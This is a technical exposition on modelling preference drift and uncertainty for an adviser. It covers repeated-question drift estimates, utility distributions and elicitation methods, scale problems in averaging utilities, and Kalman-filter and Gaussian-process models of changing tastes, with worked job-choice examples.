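An adviser who can repeat a question can look for drift fairly directly. The adviser asks many similar workers to rate how strongly they favour the shorter hours, then asks some again in the same sitting and others after a month, several months or more than a year. For each time gap, the adviser squares the difference between each worker's two answers and averages the squares over workers. Constant differences between workers cancel out because each worker is compared only with herself.

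The rating model from earlier, with a date attached to each term, is $y_t = w_t + c_t + \varepsilon_t$. Let $r$ be the variance of the response noise $\varepsilon$, which was written $\sigma^2$ before (it has nothing to do with the correlation $r$ of the last section). Two answers in the same sitting share the same taste and mood, so their expected squared difference is $2r$: each answer contributes its own noise. For answers $g$ months apart,

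$$D(g) = 2r + 2m + E\big[(w_{t+g} - w_t)^2\big],$$

where $m$ is the variance of mood between sittings. If the taste takes a random walk, meaning that it moves by independent random steps with no tendency to return, the last term is $qg$, with the drift variance $q$ now measured per month.

Suppose the average squared difference is 0.6 for repeats in one sitting and 1.1 for repeats ten months apart. The first figure gives $2r = 0.6$, so $r = 0.3$. If mood is negligible, the second gives $0.6 + 10q = 1.1$, so $q = 0.05$ a month.

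Those two figures alone can't show that mood is negligible. Without any drift, a mood variance of 0.25 would also raise the average from 0.6 to 1.1. The adviser needs further gaps to tell the explanations apart:

| Gap between answers | Noise only | Noise and mood | Noise and random-walk drift | Noise and discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same sitting | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 month | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
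| 5 months | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| 10 months | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 20 months | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.60 | 1.12 |

Response noise gives a flat line. Mood gives a step between one sitting and the next, then a flat line. Random-walk drift makes the line keep rising, whereas discovery makes it rise and then level off. The discovery column assumes that each worker discovers her real taste once, at a random time averaging three months after the first question. The most useful additional measurements here are at one month, to separate mood from drift, and at twenty months, to separate drift from discovery.

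An adviser can't estimate the drift $q$ from one worker and one question, because a single squared difference varies too much. If the answers are normally distributed, the standard error of the average squared difference over $N$ pairs is about $\sqrt{2/N}$ times that average. With 200 pairs at each gap, the estimate of $q$ is 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.013. With 20 pairs, the standard error is 0.04, which is too large to distinguish the drift from zero. When the pairs come from many workers, $q$ describes the group, and some members' preferences may be much more stable than others'.

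A drift variance of 0.05 a month is 0.6 a year, about four times the guess from research on values. A worker whose taste started at $w = 1$ in March would have an 8% chance of a taste below zero by the following January. If her taste were still 1, response noise with a variance of 0.3 would make a rating negative only 3% of the time. So if these estimates were right, a negative rating in January would be a reason to take drift seriously.

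### What can distort the result

Memory is probably the most awkward problem, because it can look like drift. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes two answers in one sitting look more consistent than they should. If the noise variance is really 0.55 and nobody's taste changes, the true value of $2r$ is 1.1, but memory could lower the observed figure to 0.6 in one sitting, and it could then rise to 1.1 as people forget. The adviser would conclude that $q$ is 0.05 when it is zero. Shuffling the layout and mixing the repeated question in with others, as Keswani and colleagues did with their pairs of patients, should help.

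Under drift, a worker's answers can also stop getting further apart after a while, as they do after a discovery, if her taste tends to return to a personal average. The adviser can distinguish drift from discovery by comparing equal gaps that start at different times. With the discovery model in the table, answers from months 0 and 5 differ by 1.02 on average, but answers from months 10 and 15 differ by only about 0.62, because nearly everyone has already found out what they like. Under drift around a constant average, the figure is the same whenever the five months begin.

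A change that all workers share needs separate treatment. If everyone steadily comes to value pay more, the average squared difference grows with the square of the time between answers, so the line bends upwards. Subtracting the average change first leaves only the variation between individuals. Preferences can also vary with the seasons. If a worker values free time more in June than in January, answers twelve months apart will agree better than answers six months apart.

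News about the jobs also raises the line, so the question should hold the facts fixed by telling the worker to suppose that both employers keep their promises. If she gradually comes to use the rating scale differently, no comparison of her ratings can reveal the change.

Some advisers will have only choices, not ratings. They can plot how often people reverse their choice when a question is repeated, but this rate levels off near one half even when tastes follow a random walk indefinitely. A plateau is therefore much weaker evidence of discovery in choices than in ratings.

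### What reasons can add

Even a perfect plot would not show why the worker's taste had changed, and the right action can depend on the reason. Cadilhac and colleagues discuss two cases from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In one, a person is excited about an expensive holiday and can book it now or wait until morning, when there is a 50% chance that they will no longer think it worth the price. In the other, a shopper at a market thinks the goods are overpriced and can ignore the hawkers, or listen to them and have a 50% chance of being talked into buying.

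The two decisions have the same structure, probabilities and payoffs. Yet it seems sensible to wait before booking the holiday and to refuse to listen at the market. In Cadilhac and colleagues' view, the standard model leaves out the person's wish not to act on impulse. Waiting to book serves that wish, while listening at the market defeats it. A model that contains only the probability of each later preference cannot represent this difference.

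Keswani and colleagues also recommend asking people for their reasons, because methods that give more weight to recent answers suit a considered change of view, while methods that are robust to noise suit careless answering.

Stated reasons can also be unreliable, because the worker may not know why her answer changed and may invent a respectable reason. Narrow questions require less self-knowledge than "why?" The adviser can ask whether she would take the shorter hours if the contract guaranteed them. If she wouldn't, loss of trust can't be the whole explanation. The adviser can ask whether her March answer was wrong at the time, or was right then and is out of date now, and whether she would still choose the pay if she had friends who were free on weekdays. The adviser can also show her both answers together and ask which one she stands by. If she says she misread the form in January, the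 adviser learns more from that than from any number of repeated ratings.

Suppose she confirms that she now prefers the better pay to the shorter hours. In March she also said she preferred the shorter hours to her present job, and her present job to the better-paid one. These three preferences form a cycle, so she must drop at least one of the older two. The better-paid job may have moved to the top of her ranking, or the shorter-hours job may have fallen to the bottom. Grüne-Yanoff defends a principle of conservatism, on which a person should keep an existing preference unless consistency or a good enough reason requires dropping it. Revising preferences takes effort, an old preference may reflect thinking the person has since forgotten, and long-term plans depend on some stability.

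Conservatism rules out reversing her whole March ranking, since that would change three comparisons when two are enough. It doesn't settle which of the two smaller revisions is right, but the adviser can find out by asking where she now ranks her present job. The adviser has no reason to discard everything else she said in March.

### When to ask again

The adviser needs to know whether preferences drift only when drift could change the decision and the resulting mistake would be worse than having to ask another question. Suppose $q = 0.05$ a month and the worker's March answer, $w = 1$, was accurate. The chance that she prefers the better pay is then 8% when she signs in January, 11% at the end of a three-month contract and 30% at the end of a five-year one. If her taste had been $w = 3$ in March, the chance in January would be about 1 in 90,000, and the adviser could treat her preference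 as stable when she signs.

A simple rule is to ask again when

$$P(\text{the old answer now points to the wrong option}) \times \text{cost of the mistake} > \text{cost of asking}.$$

If the worker can't leave for two years and being in the wrong job would cost her the equivalent of £10,000, the left side is 8% of that, or £800. An hour's conversation that costs £50 is clearly worth having. If she could leave after a month at a total cost of £500, the left side falls to £40, so the adviser may as well use the March answer. These figures slightly overstate the value of asking, because a new answer is noisy too and won't prevent every mistake. The adviser should allow for that if the two sides are close.

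Asking her in January doesn't protect her against changes in her preferences after she signs. If the contract is long, a break clause or a trial period may help her more than a more precise estimate of what she wants now. Assuming drift where there is none is also a mistake, because the adviser then discounts old answers that are still accurate.

An adviser that uses a person's answers repeatedly, for instance to set her shifts every month, must decide how often to ask her. Stigler and Becker solved a similar problem to explain habit without assuming that tastes change. A shopper who keeps going back to the same seller saves the cost of searching, but the seller's price gradually becomes less competitive. The best number of purchases between searches is $\sqrt{2C/(\delta p)}$, where $C$ is the cost of a search, $p$ is the price and $\delta$ is the rate at which the price worsens.

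For the adviser, the out-of-date price corresponds to an out-of-date answer. Suppose the monthly loss from acting on a mistaken taste is $k$ times the squared error. Under a random walk, the expected squared error due to drift is $q$ times the number of months since the last answer. Asking every $T$ months then costs, on average, $C/T + kqT/2$ a month, which is lowest at

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{kq}}.$$

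If asking costs £25, $k$ is £40 and the drift variance $q$ is 0.05, the adviser should ask every five months. If $q$ were a quarter as large, the adviser would need to ask only every ten months.

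## Representing one moment's utility as a probability distribution

The rules for asking again treated the worker's March answer as an exact measure of her taste. In practice, the adviser knows $w$ only roughly, even on the day the worker answers. A utility distribution represents this uncertainty by assigning a probability to each utility function she might have at that moment.

Traditional decision theory treats a person's utilities as known, so it doesn't assign them a probability distribution. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, proposed treating a person's utility for an outcome as a random variable, like any other unknown fact about them, and learning its distribution from records of other people's utilities.

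### Learning from other people's answers

Suppose an adviser's records suggest that workers fall into two groups. Among 70% of workers, $w$ follows a bell curve with mean 2, and among the other 30% it follows one with mean −2. Both curves have variance 1. The distribution of $w$ across all workers has two humps and is called a mixture of Gaussians.

A new worker rates her taste for the shorter hours at 1, and the response noise has variance 1. Workers in the first group are much more likely to give this rating, so the probability that she belongs to that group rises from 70% to about 95%. The chance that her $w$ is negative falls from 31% to 6%. If the adviser had fitted a single bell curve with the same overall mean and variance, that chance would have been 14%.

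Chajewska and Koller had a harder problem, because their outcomes had many features. They studied prenatal testing for Down's syndrome, where the tests can cause a miscarriage. Each outcome combined the type of test, the condition of the fetus, whether the woman lost or ended the pregnancy, what she knew about the fetus, and whether she later had a successful pregnancy. These features give 108 outcomes, or 66 without the very unlikely ones, and interviewers could cover only about ten an hour.

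To reduce the number of quantities to estimate, they assume that a utility function is a sum of smaller functions, each of which depends on only some of the features:

$$u(x) = \sum_i u_i(c_i),$$

where $c_i$ is the part of outcome $x$ that the $i$th function uses. A worker's utility for a job might be $u_1(\text{pay, hours}) + u_2(\text{hours, commute})$. The value of extra pay can then depend on the hours but not on the commute. If each feature has three possible levels, a full table of utilities has 27 entries, while this sum has only 15 free parameters.

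Each group of people $k$ may have its own way of splitting up the utility function. A member of the group has a list of coefficients $\boldsymbol\beta$ that describes the smaller functions, and the interviewer records utilities $\mathbf{u}$ with some noise:

$$\boldsymbol\beta \sim N(\boldsymbol\mu_k, \Sigma_k), \qquad \mathbf{u} = A_k\boldsymbol\beta + \boldsymbol\varepsilon, \qquad \boldsymbol\varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma_k^2 I).$$

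The matrix $A_k$ turns the coefficients into a utility for every outcome. Given one person's answers and her group, the most probable coefficients are those that minimise

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_k^2}\lVert A_k\boldsymbol\beta - \mathbf{u}\rVert^2 + (\boldsymbol\beta-\boldsymbol\mu_k)^{T}\Sigma_k^{-1}(\boldsymbol\beta-\boldsymbol\mu_k).$$

The first term penalises coefficients that fit her answers badly, and the second penalises coefficients that are unusual for her group. The second term therefore pulls coefficients inferred from strange answers towards the group's average, and has more effect when the answers are noisy. If the result is extreme, the interviewer can also check whether she was tired or misunderstood something.

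The database doesn't record who belongs to which group, and some answers are missing, so the learning algorithm alternates between two steps. It uses its current description of the groups to estimate each person's membership and coefficients, then uses those estimates to improve the description. An outer search adds or removes features from the smaller functions, refits the model, and keeps changes that make the data more probable after penalizing the model's complexity.

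The data came from a study at a prenatal diagnosis centre in San Francisco. Of its 70 women, 51 completed the whole interview, which covered 22 outcomes. Each woman valued the outcomes both by marking a scale and by choosing between gambles. These methods are known to give very different numbers, so Chajewska and Koller analysed them separately. They tried models with one, two and three groups, and the best model for both methods had three. Models with several groups scored substantially higher than models with one, and higher still when each group could split up the utility function in its own way.

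This is some evidence that the women didn't all share one pattern of preferences, but the details of the three groups are doubtful. When Chajewska and Koller tested the algorithm on artificial data from two groups, it always found the same pair of structures in samples of 10 to 100 people, whatever the true structures were. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 people to get them right or nearly right. Chajewska and Koller acknowledge that their database was too small to reveal the true structure in the population.

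### Choosing the next question

The distribution also helps an adviser decide what to ask. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, use it as a prior, meaning the adviser's beliefs before the person answers any questions. They then pick the question whose answer they expect to improve the decision most.

Let $\text{MEU}(P)$ be the expected utility of the best available option when the adviser's beliefs are $P$, and let $P_r$ be those beliefs after answer $r$. The value of a question $q$ is

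$$\text{EVOI}(q) = \sum_r \Pr(r \mid q)\,\text{MEU}(P_r) - \text{MEU}(P).$$

In the two-group example, the expected utility of the shorter hours before any question is the mean of $w$, 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.8. The better-paid job has a utility of 0, so the adviser would recommend the shorter hours. If the worker could say without error which job she prefers, the adviser would recommend the shorter hours only when $w$ is positive. This would raise the average utility to about 1.41, a gain of about 0.61 from asking the question.

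Other questions have no value because no answer would change the adviser's recommendation. For example, the adviser could ask whether the worker would still take the shorter hours if the other job paid £20,000 more instead of £8,000 more. If each £1,000 adds 0.25 to her utility, only the roughly 11% of workers with $w$ above 3 would say yes. A "no" would lower the mean of $w$ to 0.46, which is still positive, so the adviser would recommend the shorter hours after either answer.

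Chajewska and colleagues use questions called standard gambles. They set the utility of the best outcome at 1 and of the worst at 0, then ask whether the person would prefer some other outcome for certain or a gamble with probability $s$ of the best outcome and $1-s$ of the worst. If she prefers the certain outcome, its utility is above $s$, and the algorithm discards the part of the distribution below $s$. The usual procedure adjusts $s$ until she is indifferent, which takes many questions for each outcome, but this algorithm can move on to a different outcome after one answer. It stops when the expected loss from following its current recommendation instead of the best decision for that person falls below a chosen limit.

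They learned the prior from four fifths of the same 51 women's utilities and tested the algorithm on the rest. With the looser of two limits on expected loss, the algorithm asked 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1. The stricter limit required 5.9 to 9.0 questions on average and reduced the average loss to between 0.001 and 0.015. In the worst cases, the loss was 0.28 with the looser limit and 0.087 with the stricter one.

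The first question's $s$ was on average 0.41 away from the woman's point of indifference, which should make the question easy to answer. By the third question, the average distance was 0.13. However, the answers in this test came from recorded utilities, so none were careless. The database was also too small to learn the groups or the correlations between outcomes reliably, and the reported results use a simpler prior in which the utilities are independent.

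A more basic weakness is that the algorithm looks only one question ahead. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, constructs a case in which this makes it ask no questions. Six outcomes are arranged in a ring. The person's utilities are between 0.9 and 1 for two neighbouring outcomes and between 0 and 0.1 for the other four. Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the one she prefers. For each pair, there is a decision that gives an even chance of its two outcomes. A seventh decision guarantees a seventh outcome, whose utility is between 0.7 and 0.8.

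If each utility is set to the middle of its range, the safe decision is worth 0.75. If she says she loves one particular outcome, two pairs remain possible, and betting on either is worth (0.95 + 0.5)/2 = 0.725. No single answer can make a gamble better than the safe decision, so the one-step value of every question is zero. But three accurate answers are enough to identify the pair, and the right decision is then worth 0.95. Boutilier's example deducts 0.02 per question, so three questions deduct 0.06, well below the gain of 0.20.

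Boutilier plans the whole sequence of questions as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model for acting when the true state of affairs is hidden. The hidden state is the person's utility function, and the system can either ask a question or make a final decision. The value of holding beliefs $P$ is

$$V(P) = \max\Big\{\max_d EU(d,P),\; \max_q \big[-c(q) + \gamma \sum_r \Pr(r \mid q, P)\,V(P_r)\big]\Big\},$$

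where $c(q)$ is the cost of a question and $\gamma$ discounts later results. Because $V$ appears on both sides, a question gets credit for making later questions useful. The model also allows for wrong answers.

This method requires heavy computation because there are infinitely many possible beliefs and questions. Boutilier computes an approximate $V$ in advance so that the system can respond within hundredths of a second. The approximation was so loose that the system sometimes went in loops or asked nonsensical questions. The results show that planning ahead can matter, but this version was not ready to be used for advising people.

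### Distributions over whole functions

Both methods describe a utility function by a list of numbers. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions themselves, and it doesn't require the adviser to choose a formula for utility. For any finite set of options, their utilities jointly follow a Gaussian distribution. A kernel, a function of two options, gives the covariance between their utilities. Benavoli and Azzimonti give a common choice,

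$$k(x, x') = \sigma_k^2 \exp\left(-\sum_i \frac{(x_i - x_i')^2}{2\ell_i^2}\right),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$th feature of an option and $\ell_i$ controls how quickly utility can change with that feature. With $\ell = 5$ for weekly hours, the utilities of two otherwise identical jobs have a correlation of 0.92 if their hours differ by two, and 0.14 if they differ by ten. What the worker says about a 30-hour job therefore tells the adviser a lot about a 32-hour job and little about a 40-hour one.

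This flexibility helps when preferences have an irregular shape. Benavoli and Azzimonti's example is a woman choosing her home temperature, whose utility has separate peaks for exercising, working and relaxing. A straight line could not represent these peaks, and a single-peaked curve would miss two of them. Benavoli and Azzimonti use 19 comparisons between temperatures to estimate her utility across the whole range from 10 to 25°C.

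For a comparison between options $a$ and $b$, Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, use the probit model. With a utility function $f$ and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on each utility,

$$P(a \succ b \mid f) = \Phi\left(\frac{f(a)-f(b)}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Multiplying the prior by this probability for every recorded comparison, then rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior, the distribution after seeing the answers.

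With numerical ratings and Gaussian noise, the posterior is another Gaussian process, and simple matrix formulas give its mean and covariance. With comparisons, the posterior is skewed, because each answer shifts probability towards functions that agree with it. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe a way to sample from this skewed posterior directly. An older approach, which Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani used when they introduced the method in 2005, replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak. The time exact calculations take grows with the cube of the number of observations, so they are slow with large datasets, but good approximations exist.

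If the posterior is approximately Gaussian, the adviser can predict a new comparison by

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\hat f_a - \hat f_b}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right),$$

where $\hat f_a$ and $\hat f_b$ are the estimated utilities, $v$ is the posterior variance of their difference, and Simpson and Gurevych have set $\sigma^2 = 0.5$. If the shorter-hours job is ahead by 1 and $v = 3$, the predicted chance that the worker picks it is 69%. If the adviser knew the utilities exactly, it would be 84%. The chance moves towards one half when the adviser knows less, even though the best estimate of her taste is the same.

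A Gaussian process model of one person's utility can also use data from other people. Simpson and Gurevych model each person's utility function as a consensus plus a weighted mixture of shared patterns. They object to sorting people into distinct groups because two people may agree about one kind of item and disagree about the rest. This objection also applies to Chajewska and Koller's groups, since a worker might resemble one group in her attitude to pay and another in her attitude to commuting.

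### Uncertainty about a taste, or a taste that varies

A probability of 0.7 that the worker's $w$ is positive can mean two things. She may have one settled taste, and the adviser may be 70% sure that it favours shorter hours. Or her taste may vary, favouring shorter hours on 70% of days.

*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) assumes that an agent's true intentions are settled and treats a utility function as a hypothesis about them. Boutilier's POMDP also assumes that the utility function stays fixed while the system asks its questions. The variable-taste model of Moutoussis and colleagues instead assumes that preferences really vary, with people drawing a slightly different level of patience for each choice.

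Repeated questions can help show which is right, because one answer helps to predict the next only if some of her taste lasts. But careless answers also make the next answer harder to predict. In Simpson and Gurevych's account, the noise term covers both mistakes and variation in a person's choices over time, so a model of this kind can treat a real change of taste as a mistake.

Further questions narrow the distribution towards a single value if her taste is settled, but if it varies, they give the adviser a more accurate picture of the variation and the distribution stays wide. Most people are probably somewhere in between, with a fairly steady average taste and some variation around it. An adviser should then keep one variance for the uncertainty about the average and another for the variation around it, because asking more questions reduces only the first.

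Neither variance includes drift, which would change the average. Chajewska and colleagues suggest that probabilistic models could also represent the chance that a user's preferences will change, though they call this use more philosophically controversial.

### Averaging expected utility

Once the adviser has a utility distribution, the usual rule is to calculate the expected utility of each option under every possible utility function, then average the results using the functions' probabilities. Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, studies this rule, which for a distribution $p(u)$ gives an option $d$ the value

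$$EEU(d) = \int EU(d,u)\,p(u)\,du.$$

Chajewska and colleagues use the same rule to make recommendations. The rule has a serious problem, because its answer depends on how the adviser writes down the utility functions.

Let A be the shorter-hours job and B the better-paid one. The worker's utility function assigns 1 to A and 0 to B with probability 0.6, and 0 to A and 1 to B with probability 0.4. A's expected utility is therefore 0.6 and B's is 0.4, so the adviser recommends A.

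Doubling the numbers in the second function, so that A gets 0 and B gets 2, leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. But B's average is now 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, while A's is still 0.6, so the adviser recommends B even though neither the worker nor the adviser's beliefs about her have changed.

Adding a constant to one function doesn't cause this problem. If the adviser adds 10 to both numbers in the second function, both averages rise by 4 and A keeps its lead. So the zero points don't matter, as long as the choice of job doesn't affect which utility function she has. The units do matter, because if the second function's numbers are multiplied by $k$, B wins whenever $0.4k > 0.6$, or $k > 1.5$.

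A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi offers partial support for averaging. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) explains that if a society and all its members maximise expected utility, and the society respects any preference its members share, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. If we treat the worker's possible utility functions as the members of such a society, the theorem supports taking a weighted sum of them, but it doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying a function by 2 has the same effect on the sum as doubling its weight, so probabilities alone can't determine the result.

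### Ways of fixing the scale

The simplest common scale sets the best outcome in every utility function to 1 and the worst to 0. Chajewska and colleagues use this range, as does Boutilier's POMDP. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* favours it because it also rules out infinite utilities. With only the two jobs, this scale gives the original result, in which A wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

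This rule assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally whichever function is right. The result also depends on which outcomes the adviser includes. Suppose the adviser adds unemployment, which the worker likes least under either function. If she has the first function, unemployment may be so much worse than either job that A gets 1 and B gets 0.9. If she has the second, B gets 1 and A gets 0.2. A's average is then 0.68 and B's is 0.94, so the recommendation changes to B, even if there is no chance of her becoming unemployed.

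Putting everyone's ratings on the same numerical scale doesn't solve the problem either. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, analyse studies in which people rate computer-generated text. On a scale from 0 to 100, one person may use only 0 to 10 and another only 90 to 100. They cite Boutilier's proof that, given a standard continuity assumption about preferences, utilities can be averaged if all the possible utility functions agree on which outcomes are best and worst and assign them the same two numbers. They think translation studies may meet this condition because researchers can show raters a correct and an incorrect translation, whereas for stories there is no single best answer to show.

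The worker's two functions fail the condition, since A is best under one and worst under the other. The adviser could fix this by adding a job with short hours and high pay, which she would like best under either function, and one with long hours and low pay, which she would like least. Suppose that on the scale set by these two jobs, the first function gives A 0.7 and B 0.5, and the second gives A 0.3 and B 0.8. B has the higher average, 0.62 against 0.54, because it is 0.5 better than A under the second function and only 0.2 worse under the first. The scale measures both differences against the gap between the two added jobs, but the adviser still has to assume that this gap matters equally under both functions.

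Money is another possible unit. Boutilier suggests that readers who worry about the scale can treat utility as expected monetary value. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) develops the more general idea of a common numeraire, a shared yardstick for measuring every utility function. For the worker, the choice of yardstick can decide the matter. Suppose she values each weekly hour saved at £1,200 a year with probability 0.6, and at £400 a year with probability 0.4. Ten hours are then worth either £4,000 more or £4,000 less than the £8,000 of extra pay:

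| Unit | Lead of shorter hours if an hour is worth £1,200 | Lead if an hour is worth £400 | Average lead | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pounds a year | 4,000 | −4,000 | 800 | shorter hours |
| hours a week | 3.3 | −10 | −2 | better pay |

Measuring utility in pounds assumes that an extra pound matters equally under both functions, and measuring it in hours assumes the same of an extra hour. These assumptions can't both be true here, because an hour is worth a different number of pounds under each function. Money is a more sensible unit when the adviser is unsure about something unrelated to money, such as which of two offices the worker would prefer.

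In models of noisy choice, the noise provides a scale for utility. Simpson and Gurevych fix the noise variance and let the spread of the utilities vary, so a utility difference of 1 corresponds to equally consistent choices for everyone. This is convenient for predicting choices. Using these utilities for recommendations, however, assumes that people who answer more consistently have more at stake, although they may just be more careful.

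An adviser can avoid the scale by recommending the job the worker is more likely to prefer, which is A. But this treats a slight preference the same as a desperate one. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose a related method, in which raters who have seen stories from two systems estimate the probability that they would prefer one system to the other. This method recovered all five preferences the researchers expected, while averaging ratings on a five-point scale recovered two. But their raters could decide how much the good and bad stories mattered, whereas an adviser who only compares probabilities loses that information.

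The adviser might therefore ask the worker which mistake would be worse: taking the better-paid job if she turns out to value time, or taking the shorter hours if she turns out to value money. Her answer would reflect what she wants today, so it wouldn't show how to compare her earlier and later selves. For today's decision, though, the adviser only needs to know whether the second mistake would be more than 1.5 times as bad as the first. This comparison matters less with better evidence about her taste. If the probability of the first function were 0.95, the second mistake would have to be more than 19 times as bad to change the recommendation.

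## Modelling gradual drift

A utility distribution describes what the worker may want on one day. An adviser who asks her in March and again in January also needs a rule for how that distribution changes in between. If her taste moves gradually, the simplest rule is a random walk, in which each month's $w$ equals the previous month's $w$ plus a small random step. Combined with the rating model, this gives

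$$w_t = w_{t-1} + \eta_t, \quad \eta_t \sim N(0, q), \qquad y_t = w_t + \varepsilon_t, \quad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0, r).$$

Statisticians call this a state-space model, because a hidden state (here, her taste) evolves by a probabilistic rule and the adviser sees only noisy responses that depend on it. The steps are independent of each other and of the response noise. For simplicity, the model leaves out day-to-day mood and assumes she uses the rating scale the same way throughout. The example below uses $q = 0.05$ a month and $r = 0.3$, the values the adviser obtained earlier by repeating a question to similar workers.

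### Predicting and updating

Suppose that after her last answer the adviser's beliefs about $w$ follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $P$. Then $g$ months pass without another answer. Her taste is as likely to have risen as to have fallen, so the mean stays at $m$, but each month adds $q$ to the variance:

$$M = P + gq.$$

When a new rating $y$ arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the density of this bell curve by the probability density of the rating given $w$. The logarithm of the product is, apart from a constant,

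$$-\frac{(w-m)^2}{2M} - \frac{(y-w)^2}{2r}.$$

This is quadratic in $w$, so the result is another bell curve. Its peak is where $(w-m)/M = (y-w)/r$, and solving for $w$ gives the new mean:

$$m_{\text{new}} = m + K(y-m), \qquad K = \frac{M}{M+r}, \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1-K)M.$$

The gain $K$ is the fraction of the way the estimate moves towards the new answer. It is close to 1 when the adviser knows little and the answers are precise, and close to 0 when the adviser knows a lot and the answers are imprecise. Repeating the two steps gives the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. *Filtering Beats Fine Tuning* (2026) emphasises that the filter is the exact Bayesian solution for linear models with Gaussian noise.

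Suppose the adviser's estimate in March has mean 1.0 and variance 0.2, and the worker gives a rating of −1.0 ten months later. If her taste is fixed, the variance just before the new rating is still 0.2. If her taste drifts, which adds 0.05 to the variance each month, the variance has grown to 0.2 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.7.

| | Fixed taste | Drifting taste |
|---|---|---|
| variance before the January answer | 0.2 | 0.7 |
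| gain | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| new mean | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| new variance | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| chance that $w$ is negative | 28% | 81% |
| recommendation | shorter hours | better pay |

Both models use the same two pieces of evidence, and their recommendations differ only because the evidence was collected ten months apart. The March estimate and the January answer are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the recommendation changes once the gain exceeds one half. With these values of $q$ and $r$, the gain exceeds one half when the gap is longer than two months.

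The January answer was 2 points lower than the March estimate. The drift model divides this difference in proportion to the variances of its possible causes, which are 0.2 for error in the March estimate, 0.5 for drift and 0.3 for response noise in January. It therefore attributes 0.4 points to March error, 1.0 to drift and 0.6 to noise. This lowers the best estimate of her taste in March from 1.0 to 0.6, so the adviser should still conclude that she probably preferred shorter hours in March.

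### Recency weighting

Now suppose the worker rates the jobs every month. Each month adds 0.05 to the variance and each answer removes some of it. The two effects balance when $KM = q$, which gives $M = 0.15$ and a gain of 0.15/0.45, or one third. The variance is then 0.10 after each answer.

With a constant gain, the estimate is a weighted sum of all her answers:

$$m_t = K y_t + K(1-K)y_{t-1} + K(1-K)^2 y_{t-2} + \dots$$

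The latest answer has a weight of 33%, the one before it 22%, and the one before that 15%. Every answer loses a third of its weight each month, so an answer from ten months ago has a weight of 0.6%.

Many systems discount old data by a constant factor $\gamma$ per period without mentioning a model of drift. For regular ratings, this is equivalent in the long run to assuming a random walk with

$$\frac{q}{r} = \frac{(1-\gamma)^2}{\gamma}.$$

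A factor of 2/3 implies that monthly drift variance is a sixth of the noise variance, as in the example, while a factor of 0.95 implies that it is about 0.26% of the noise variance. The filter is more flexible than a constant factor because its gain rises after a long gap between answers and is higher when the adviser has few answers. If the adviser in the example starts with no information, the gains on the first four answers are 1, 0.54, 0.41 and 0.37.

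Discounting old answers also has a cost, since it throws away information if her taste is in fact fixed. After 30 monthly answers, the variance of the error in estimating her current taste is:

| Estimate | Taste is fixed | Taste drifts |
|---|---|---|
| plain average of all answers | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| drift filter | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| latest answer alone | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If her taste is fixed, the filter does only as well as a plain average of five answers. If it drifts, the plain average of $n$ answers has an error variance of

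$$\frac{r}{n} + q\,\frac{(n-1)(2n-1)}{6n}.$$

The first term shrinks as answers accumulate, but the second grows, so using more old answers eventually makes the estimate worse. In this example, wrongly assuming drift adds 0.05 to the error variance, and wrongly ignoring it adds 0.39.

The choice matters much less with a short history. After five answers, the plain average has an error variance of 0.12 under drift, compared with 0.10 for the filter. The average is also more accurate than the latest answer alone when the adviser has up to 18 monthly answers. *LATTE* (2026), which forecasts users' preferences to personalise a language model, makes a similar point about preferences that follow a straight-line trend. A static average can be more accurate than the latest observation if drift is small relative to noise, while a forecast that follows the trend can remove the average's lag.

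### Other shapes of drift

The variance of a random walk grows without limit. At 0.05 a month, drift would add 12 to the variance of the worker's taste over 20 years, three times the assumed variance between workers. If a person's tastes vary around a lasting temperament, a mean-reverting model is more plausible:

$$w_t = \mu + \phi(w_{t-1} - \mu) + \eta_t, \qquad 0 < \phi < 1.$$

Suppose her personal average $\mu$ is 0.5 and $\phi = 0.95$, so that 5% of any deviation disappears each month. Before she answers in January, the forecast has mean 0.80 and variance 0.40. Her rating of −1.0 lowers the estimate to −0.23, which still indicates a preference for the better pay. But the forecast then moves back towards 0.5 and becomes positive within eight months, whereas the random walk's forecast stays at −0.4. For a long contract, the type of drift can therefore matter more than the January estimate,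 and the adviser needs answers from widely separated dates to determine it.

Gaussian processes can model more patterns of change. The previous section used them for utility as a function of a job's features, but the input can also be time, with a kernel that specifies how strongly tastes at two dates are related. *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics* (Maystre, Kristof and Grossglauser, 2019) describes several kernels. The Wiener kernel gives a continuous-time random walk, the simplest Matérn kernel gives mean reversion, and a linear kernel gives a steady trend. A piecewise-constant kernel allows abrupt changes at known dates. Adding kernels combines their effects, so a model can include both a lasting personal average and slow variation around it.

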